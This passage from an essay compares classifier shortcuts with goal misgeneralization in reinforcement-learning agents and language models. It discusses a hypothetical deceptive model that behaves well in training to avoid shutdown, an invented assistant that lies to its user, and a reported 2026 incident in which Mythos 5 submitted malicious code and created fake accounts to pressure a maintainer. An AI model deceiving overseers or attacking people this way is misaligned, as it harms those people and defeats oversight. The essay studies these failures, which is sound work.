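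Simply rewarding disagreement wouldn't work, because one head could use the background and the other could give the opposite answer on every unlabelled image, leaving both dependent on the background. The mutual information in this case would also be 0.69. A head could reduce it to zero by giving every unlabelled image the same label, so the method includes another penalty to keep each head's mix of answers realistic.

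To choose between the heads, the program finds the unlabelled images on which they disagree most. A person labels a few of these, and the program keeps the head that gets more of them right. The person can also choose without labels, by looking at a map of which parts of a training image each head responds to.

On the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, Lee and colleagues' method reached 82.4% worst-group accuracy. Two independently trained networks reached 34.8% together, and choosing the better one raised this only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned the background. With four labelled images from the new setting, Lee and colleagues' method also did better than last-layer retraining did with 128.

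It was much less successful on the celebrity portraits, where it got 55.0% in the worst group, compared with 81.1% for Just Train Twice. But Just Train Twice used group labels to choose its settings, and without them it got 40.6%.

One version of the search over candidate causes in imitation used a similar idea and queried the expert about the states where the candidate policies disagreed most. Armstrong and colleagues applied the idea to CoinRun, which they believe was the first use of such a method in reinforcement learning. Their agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins without receiving any reward. The algorithm compared screens from these levels with training screens that had or hadn't led to a reward, and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the end of the level and one for getting the coin. A person can choose between them by looking at one typical image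 for each.

When no person chose between the two rewards, an agent trained on their average got the coin in 65.42% of levels, halfway between the standard agent's score and the 71.70% of the agent trained on the reward a person chose. Averaging helps here because a path to one target often passes near the other, but it would help less if pursuing one goal ruled out the other.

This is the closest thing to a direct transfer of a shortcut remedy to a proxy goal. It also bears on step two, because the method is designed to counter a preference for the easiest rule. But the transfer is less impressive than it looks, because the step that separates the two goals is itself a form of image classification, in which the algorithm has to find two ways of telling rewarding screens from unrewarding ones. The agent trains only afterwards, on the reward that somebody has picked. The experiment is therefore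 better evidence of the ambiguity of the screens than of what the agent's own network had learned. The improved agent also missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels.

### Asking for help in the middle of a level

An agent could also ask for help while it is playing. When Trinh and colleagues' CoinRun agent was uncertain, it asked a more capable agent which move to make. This second agent stood in for a human supervisor and had trained with coins in random places.

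The researchers tried five measures of uncertainty, such as how low a probability the agent gave to its most likely move. In tests on 1,000 levels, the agent did better with each of the five than it did without help, even when it asked for help very rarely, and no measure was significantly better than the others. But most requests came too late, when the agent was already at the right-hand wall.

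They then used an anomaly detector, a program that scores how unusual an input is compared with the training inputs. It barely improved on the uncertainty measures when given the raw screen, presumably because a coin takes up so few pixels. It did clearly better when given the features that the agent's network computed.

With the same number of requests, an agent that asked for help at random moments did significantly better than one that asked when it was uncertain, and about as well as the one with the anomaly detector. Random requests come at every stage of a level, so some come before the agent has passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues also trained two programs on the test levels to decide when the supervisor should take over. Both did much better than any of these methods, and better than the supervisor playing alone, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

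The comparison with Lee and colleagues' classifier suggests why uncertainty was such a poor guide. Their method finds ambiguous images by checking where two rules disagree, but the coin agent had learned only one. Running to the right had worked in every training level, so an agent that knows only that rule has no reason to be uncertain as it passes a coin. If it had kept two candidate goals, it could have asked whenever the two required different moves.

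### Feedback from a language model

Human answers are expensive, and an agent that trains for millions of steps may need a lot of them. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) tested whether a language model could supply them. They used the cheese maze from Langosco and colleagues' experiments, where the cheese is always in a region around the top right corner during training.

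They trained an agent for 50 million steps on the ordinary reward, then paused training to give GPT-4 Turbo samples of the agent's behaviour and ask how this training might fail to teach the right goal. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location and suggested moving the cheese around.

Nait El Barj and Sautory followed this suggestion only when collecting feedback. They ran the agent in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere, wrote out 158 of its runs as text, and had GPT-4 choose the better run in each of 1,800 pairs. GPT-4 slightly favoured whichever run came second, so they asked about each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. They then trained a reward model on these choices and used it as the reward for the agent's last 25 million steps, in the original mazes.

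With the new reward, the agent got the cheese more often in test mazes for seven sizes of the training region, with the largest improvement at size 4. There was no improvement at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. The reward model may well have learned to reward reaching the cheese rather than the corner, but in those mazes the two were always in the same place, so the agent was never rewarded differently for them.

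The original reward was also correct, so correctness alone doesn't explain the improvement at the other sizes. Nait El Barj and Sautory think the learned reward penalised the agent for going to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere, whereas the original gave it zero for every move that didn't reach the cheese. This resembles giving extra weight to exceptions, but here the language model supplies the weight. Nait El Barj and Sautory seem to have trained only one agent for each combination of reward and region size, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

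### Language models as the patients

A simple version of the same treatment has also worked on language models. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) tuned language models to classify text, for example by detecting harmful requests, and then changed the instruction to "is the user French?" On text similar to the tuning data, a model still answered yes to the kinds of harm it had learned to detect, although it would have answered correctly before the tuning. The tuning data had been consistent with both "follow the instruction" and "look for harm".

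Further training on general instruction-following largely fixed this and only slightly reduced accuracy on the original task. The extra examples probably acted as distinguishing cases, because a model that ignored their instructions would get them wrong. As with randomly placed coins, varied data worked here, but the result doesn't test the more specialised methods.

Varied data can also miss the cases that matter. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*. They tuned a small Gemma model to answer as one of two characters, each about half the time. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses to answer those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers only on questions labelled A. Accuracy on those questions rose from 40% to 63%,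 while accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero.

Training had changed which character the model answered as. The paper explains this with a simplified model in which each character $i$ has a share $w_i$ of the answers and an average training reward $r_i$. The characters themselves stay fixed, and training adjusts only their shares:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\,\pi_i(y \mid x), \qquad w_i \to 0 \ \text{ if } \ r_i < \max_j r_j$$

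Alice gets more reward than Bob on questions with label A, so Bob's share shrinks to zero. Only Bob answers questions with label B, so those questions then go unanswered. The reward on A questions doesn't penalize refusing B questions.

In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers to those questions, but it still underperformed on questions from 2026 and 2027. Further training on questions from 2026 fixed its performance for that year but not for 2027. Kirk and Krueger had considered continued tuning on fresh data as a possible answer to changing conditions, but this model would still underperform on each new year's questions until it was trained on them. Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built in this failure, so their experiments show that it can happen, not that it is likely.

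### When nobody can supply the right answer

In any system, a remedy needs cases where the shortcut or proxy goal leads to a different answer from the intended one, and some source of information about the right answer in those cases. Methods differ in where they get the cases and the information.

| Method | Where the distinguishing cases come from | What identifies the intended rule or goal |
|---|---|---|
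| Group DRO | Rare training images, marked by group | The training labels |
| Just Train Twice | Mistakes of a first network | The training labels |
| Minimax regret | Levels with high estimated regret | The programmed reward |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | Unlabelled images from the new setting | A few new labels, or a person's inspection |
| Armstrong and colleagues' method | Unrewarded play in new levels | A person's choice between two images |
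| Asking for help | Whatever the agent meets in use | The supervisor |

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, give a general proof of what can go wrong if the cases are missing. Let $U$ be the training objective and $\tilde{U}$ a different goal. Training is ambiguous between them if they have the same best policies in every training situation $\sigma$ in the set $S$:

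$$\arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[U] = \arg\max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}^{\pi}[\tilde{U}] \quad \text{for all } \sigma \in S$$

Suppose the training method might return any agent that performs perfectly in those situations, and that pursuing $\tilde{U}$ goes badly wrong in some other situation. The method may then return an agent that pursues $\tilde{U}$ there, even if all the training feedback was correct.

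The word "may" is needed because the proof assumes a method that doesn't favour any of the agents that perform perfectly in training. Real networks have inductive biases, which could happen to favour the intended goal. The related impossibility result covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone. Lee and colleagues' option of checking which part of an image each head responds to uses more than behaviour, so it could in principle settle a question that the training labels leave open. Their method still needs unlabelled exceptions to separate the heads first.

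Sometimes the cases that would separate two goals are easy to produce, but nobody can label them correctly. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, an AI system learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. The engineer labels all the training code correctly, so "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" fit the labels equally well. Only code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice separates the two, and the engineer will label that code wrongly.

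None of the remedies in the table can solve this problem if the engineer is the only source of answers. Giving such code more weight would strengthen the wrong rule, and asking the same engineer again would repeat the mistake. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume a reliable reward on distinguishing levels and acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in exactly these unusual cases. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every agent that performs perfectly in training must learn to predict the engineer's judgement instead of the truth. Waterbirds doesn't have this problem, because anyone who can recognise a gull can label it as easily over a forest as over a lake.

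## Where the likeness fails

Anyone can label a gull, but the engineer in the last example couldn't label the subtlest bugs. That difference comes from the supervisor, but the systems also differ. A classifier gives one answer per picture, whereas an agent's actions affect what it later learns from, and its skill can get it into very bad situations. Some systems also seem to represent what people want and still do something else. Each difference could be an objection to the claim that shortcuts and proxy goals share a mechanism.

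### Classifiers with goals

In an appendix, Shah and colleagues describe four image classifiers, all from other teams' work, as having misgeneralized goals:

| Intended goal | Misgeneralized goal | Reason for suspecting it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect skin tumours | Detect rulers | The classifier called a lesion malignant more often when the picture contained a ruler |
| Detect pneumonia | Detect the hospital | It predicted pneumonia more often for hospitals with sicker patients |
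| Detect criminals | Detect smiles | Critics suggested that the "non-criminals" in the photographs were smiling and the "criminals" frowning |
| Detect wolves | Detect snow | The researchers had deliberately used only wolf pictures with snow in them |

Shah and colleagues also list the capabilities that each system keeps. The agent in their monster game can still collect apples, collect shields and dodge monsters, and an observer can watch it do all three. For all four classifiers, they list "image feature detection", which is hard to separate from detecting the ruler or the snow.

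Not all of the examples fit the paper's definition, which requires that a little tuning would make the system do the intended task well. The wolf classifier might fit, since retraining one layer was enough for the waterbird classifier. The criminality classifier almost certainly wouldn't, because we have no good reason to think a photograph of a face reveals whether someone is a criminal. (Shah and colleagues say they don't endorse that research.) The pneumonia classifier is doubtful because a rule that used the hospital did better on the training data, not just equally well.

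Shah and colleagues also wanted each of their main examples to do nearly as well as possible at some non-trivial task, so that they could call that task its goal. The original waterbird network doesn't meet this standard for detecting water, because it got most waterbirds on land right and a pure water detector would have got them all wrong. The network whose training was stopped early did get nearly all of them wrong, so "detect water" describes it well. Both networks can be described as adding up evidence from the bird and the background, with different weights. Describing them as having goals requires deciding how much a network must rely on the background before its goal counts as detecting water.

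Langosco and colleagues think that skill and goal are difficult to separate in supervised learning. They give the example of adversarial images, which contain changes too small for people to notice but cause a classifier to give the wrong answer. The classifier may be malfunctioning, or it may be competently using a faint pattern that really does predict the label. In reinforcement learning, they say, capabilities and goals roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, meaning what each action leads to, and understanding the reward. The standard formula for the best action in state $s$ keeps these apart:

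$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

$R(s,a)$ is the immediate reward, $T(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s'$, and $V(s')$ is the best return the agent can expect from there. An agent with the right $T$ and the wrong $R$ would pursue the wrong goal efficiently. A classifier's answer doesn't affect which picture comes next, so the term containing $T$ and $V$ is the same for every answer and doesn't affect which one is best. The choice depends only on $R(s,a)$, which for a classifier is whether answer $a$ is right for picture $s$. If a classifier is wrong about that, there is no difference between lacking skill and having the wrong goal.

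The best reply is that no one has shown that the coin agent stores these two things separately either. Its policy has no memory and turns each screen into a choice of button, much as a classifier turns a picture into a label. The separation exists in the environment and in the observer's description of the behaviour, but not necessarily in the network. Shah and colleagues' definition allows for this. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the practice of predicting what a system will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals.

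By that standard, the reinterpretation is useful if it predicts something that "shortcut" doesn't. It does so for a maze-solving mouse, because a mouse whose goal is the top right corner should get there even in a new maze where the first correct move is down or to the left. It adds no such prediction for the snow detector or the waterbird classifier. It also doesn't help to predict which rule a classifier will learn, since Shah and colleagues acknowledge that thinking in terms of goal misgeneralization shows only that both outcomes are possible.

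They do make one good argument from the classifiers. Developers often fail to include the right variety in their training data even for image classification, which is relatively simple, so anticipating everything a more general system will meet looks harder still. But this argument does not depend on classifiers having goals.

### Correlations that the agent creates

The coin was at the end of every level, a correlation that existed before the agent began to play. An agent can also create a correlation through its own behaviour, which *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) calls policy confounding.

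The main example is a small maze with two goals at the far end, one green and one purple. The agent sees a green or purple signal only once, at the start. It gains 1 point for reaching the goal of that colour, loses 1 point for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 points for every step. It can always observe its location, but it apparently has to remember the colour until it reaches the far end.

A trained agent doesn't need to remember the signal's colour. Once it has found a short path to each goal, it goes up at the start if the signal is green and down if it is purple. From then on, its location depends on what the signal was, so it can use its location to choose the right goal. The researchers then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agent slip from the upper path to the lower one or vice versa. Agents trained with PPO, the method used for the coin agent, could no longer choose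 the right goal.

Let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent still uses, which here is its location. Policy $\pi$ confounds it if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s), a) \neq R^{\pi}(do(\Phi(s)), a)$$

or if a similar inequality holds for what happens next. When the agent arrives at the green goal by its usual path, the reward is always +1, because it goes there only after a green signal. If someone put the agent at the green goal regardless of the signal, the reward could be +1 or −1, with an average of zero if the two signals were equally common.

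This changes the first step of the proposed mechanism. While the agent is still exploring at random, its location is a poor predictor of the signal, so the training data favour remembering the colour. As the agent improves, its location matches the signal more and more often, until its new experience no longer distinguishes between them. Cases that would distinguish them are still possible in the original maze, but the agent has stopped visiting them. The equivalent for a bird classifier would be a training set whose backgrounds matched the birds half the time at first and always by the end, because the classifier was improving.

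The learning curves support this account. In three small environments, the PPO agents' scores on the altered version rose at first and then fell as the agents settled on one route. DQN, a method that stores past experience and keeps learning from it, continued to do well on both versions. But in the green and purple maze, when the researchers cut its store from 100,000 experiences to 10,000, DQN got worse too, presumably because the store no longer included its early wandering. The problem went away when DQN kept making 10% of its moves at random.

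Random moves aren't a general solution. Replacing 20% of the PPO agent's moves with random ones prevented the decline in the green and purple maze, but random moves weren't enough in another environment. There, the agent had to pick up a key at one end of a corridor and open a door at the other, but it couldn't see whether it was carrying the key. It learned to infer this from its position, and the inference failed when it started next to the door without the key.

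The later steps are familiar. The network drops a variable it no longer needs, the ice breaks the correlation, and the agent carries on as before. So policy confounding looks like shortcut learning with a different source for the correlation, and the remedy has to suit that source. Adding more levels may not help an agent that settles into a fixed route through each one, because it needs to keep experiencing other routes. It is less clear how often this happens outside small grid worlds. Suau and colleagues leave the question open, but cite earlier studies in which agents came to rely on timers, their own posture or their previous actions.

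*Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on policy confounding, points out that research on confounding in imitation deals with cases where the agent doesn't help to create the correlation. The human driver, for example, creates the link between brake light and braking, and the network breaks it, whereas the agent in the maze creates the link itself and the ice breaks it.

### Is "move right" a goal?

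An agent acting out of habit can look as if it is pursuing a goal. Suau and colleagues compare their agents to someone who sets off for the grocery store on a Sunday and absent-mindedly drives towards work. The driver steers competently to the wrong place but still wants groceries. Similarly, an agent that slips on the ice and walks straight to the wrong goal may have lost track of the signal while still valuing the two goals correctly. An observer can't tell from the path alone whether the agent lost track of the signal or values the goals wrongly.

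The coin agent's behaviour is also ambiguous, even after the test with the permeable wall. Langosco and colleagues accept that objectives other than "move right" might also explain it, and say that showing one plausible proxy is enough for their purposes. But "move right" could itself be either a goal or a habit of pressing right and jumping. Progress in CoinRun is mostly to the right, so the two would rarely produce different moves.

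Levels where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end would help show whether it values being on the right or just has a habit of moving right. An agent that values being on the right should learn or find the detour if it is otherwise capable of one, whereas an agent with the habit would keep jumping against an obstacle. The mouse's mazes already require such detours, and it still gets to the corner, so it is a better example of an agent with a proxy goal than the coin agent, which is the standard example.

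This ambiguity makes it harder to use CoinRun to connect the two fields. If the agent learned a habit, it closely resembles a classifier that learned a shortcut, which supports the idea of a common mechanism. But CoinRun then provides less evidence about the problem that worries alignment researchers, an agent that finds new ways to reach the wrong goal.

### How bad a failure can get

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous than a capability failure. An incompetent agent risks only accidents, they say, but an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can use its skills to reach "arbitrarily bad states". The agent that followed a misleading partner and did worse than random is a small example.

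Classifiers can also do worse than random. The ordinary classifier of coloured digits did far worse than a coin toss after the colours reversed. A skilled agent differs from a classifier in how many options it can choose from.

Shah and colleagues' flight-booking program shows why this matters. It ended up choosing the flight that Alice would like least. Suppose, for illustration, that each flight's value to her is a random number between 0 and 1, and that the program ranks flights in exactly the wrong order. It will always pick the worst of the $N$ flights available, whose expected value is

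$$\frac{1}{N+1}$$

This is 0.33 with two flights, 0.1 with nine and 0.01 with 99, whereas a random choice averages 0.5 however many flights there are. A classifier with two labels has only two options, while an agent that makes ten moves, with four possibilities each time, has over a million sequences to choose from. Most proxies aren't the exact opposite of the intended goal, but when the two conflict, searching more thoroughly for options that score well on the proxy can produce a worse result.

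An agent's mistakes can also change the conditions that other systems depend on. Shah and colleagues discuss "fixed" features of training, such as the absence of a pandemic or a major world war, which developers may not think to vary. If one of these changes, a few AI systems may fail, and their failures may make the world even less like the one the others were trained in. In their most extreme story, a programming system has learned the goal of getting people to click "merge" on its code. Writing useful code is the best way to do this until the system can steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the story quite implausible as told but know of no technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

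One reply is that harm depends on where people use a system as well as on its type. The coin agent can at worst miss 10 points, whereas a classifier that relied on chest tubes could miss a collapsed lung. The other is that the cause of a failure can't be inferred from its severity, since a loose bolt can rattle a shelf or bring down an aircraft.

The second reply seems right, so this difference doesn't count against a shared mechanism, but it does affect what counts as a successful remedy. Correctly labeling 90% of the bird pictures in the group a classifier handles worst is a very good result. The same success rate might not be good enough for an agent if nobody can undo its failures.

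### Knowing what people want

A system that relies on a shortcut is in some sense mistaken, but a system can pursue a proxy goal while being right about what people want. In another of Shah and colleagues' hypothetical examples, an AI assistant arranges Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when she usually meets friends in restaurants. It learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange whatever she prefers. When the pandemic arrives, it may know that she would rather have a video call and still try to persuade her to eat out. In their invented dialogue, the assistant tells her that vaccinated people can't catch COVID.

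Their more worrying example is a deceptive model, which pursues an undesired goal but behaves exactly like the intended model throughout training because it knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. The strongest reason for treating deception as part of the same problem is that training again can't distinguish between two systems that score the same. A system could acquire a proxy goal through ordinary underspecification and only later learn enough about people to understand that they wanted something else.

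The comparison with shortcuts fails once a model becomes deceptive. Moving the coin during training exposes the coin agent's proxy because the agent follows the proxy and misses the reward. Extra training examples wouldn't expose a deceptive model this way, because it would give the intended answers to avoid being shut down. Its behaviour would change later, when it judged that it could succeed, rather than in response to a new background or a moved coin. Adding cases that distinguish the intended rule from the wrong one has worked for both classifiers and agents, but it relies on the system acting on the wrong rule during training.

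Shah and colleagues therefore suggest searching the network's internal computation for knowledge that its actions aren't what people intended, and using other models to help evaluate it. The search could succeed only because a deceptive model has this knowledge, which a merely confused one lacks. They warn that training a model to pass these checks could produce one that passes them by deception.

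Recent tests have found a gap between what a model says about harm and what it does. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models' hacking abilities when some of them took actions against real people outside the test. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). The attempt caused no real-world harm.

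Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed the situation in simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). The model frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers also repeatedly edited the summary of the model's earlier actions to state that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, but this didn't lower the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

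While carrying out the task, the model often reasoned that the people were simulated and gave invalid justifications for thinking so, so it would be too simple to conclude that it knew they were real and didn't care. Its belief, if it had one, seemed to depend on whether it was answering a question or deciding what to do next. In an earlier account of the incident, UK AISI said it couldn't yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

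According to the Indian Express, UK AISI attributes the attacks to "motivated reasoning", in which a model's reasoning is biased towards conclusions that let it continue with its approach. Mythos 5 gave bad reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, but never for thinking they were real. The abstract of Järviniemi and colleagues' report doesn't attribute the attacks to a spurious cue. In the experiments on shortcuts, researchers identified a misleading feature by changing it and watching the answer change. Here they changed the information that ought to have mattered and the behaviour stayed the same, which shows that this information didn't control the behaviour but doesn't identify what did.

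The situation can't be the whole explanation, because other models behaved differently in it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. However, Järviniemi and colleagues found similar problems in models from several companies, though the problems were especially prominent in Mythos 5.

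Four incidents in another set of tests are easier to describe as confusion, because the models had been misinformed. Anthropic says that Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, when a configuration mistake had connected it. The obvious thing to try with a misinformed system is to give it correct information. Doing so did not help in UK AISI's replays, which suggests that the problem there was different.

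But ignoring relevant information doesn't prove that a system knows better. The agent that followed a misleading partner ignored its own penalties, and few people would say it understood what its designers wanted. Unlike that agent, Mythos 5 could state the harm when asked. Even so, a correct answer is weaker evidence of knowledge from a network than from a person, because the network may not use the same information when it acts. The waterbird classifier also contained information about the bird that its answers often didn't reflect.

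For now, the replays are therefore not evidence for a common mechanism. They would be if researchers found a cue that predicted the behaviour in training and showed that changing the cue changed the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues' advice doesn't depend on the cause of the behaviour. They recommend treating undesired behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning includes the claim that the situation is simulated.

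### The four cases compared

The table's third column describes two different kinds of failure. Outside changes break the correlation for the waterbird classifier and the coin agent, while the cloned driver and the policy trained on a learned reward break it through their own behavior. For the reward model, "skill" refers to the policy trained on its scores.

| System | What it confuses | What breaks the correlation | Does skill survive? | What signal would correct it |
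|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird classifier | The background with the bird | A bird on the other background | Partly: it can recognise the bird but often doesn't rely on it | Labels for images where bird and background don't match |
| Cloned driver | An effect of braking with a reason to brake | The network taking over from the human | Often not: the car may fail to stop, or never move off | The expert's answers in situations the network reaches, or rewards from driving |
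| Coin agent | The end of the level, or moving right, with getting the coin | A coin placed elsewhere | Yes: it still gets past enemies and obstacles | The original reward, on levels with the coin in other places |
| Reward model | A feature that accompanies good behaviour with good behaviour itself | A policy that seeks high scores | Often: the policy can be good at earning the wrong reward | Reliable human comparisons of what the new policy does |
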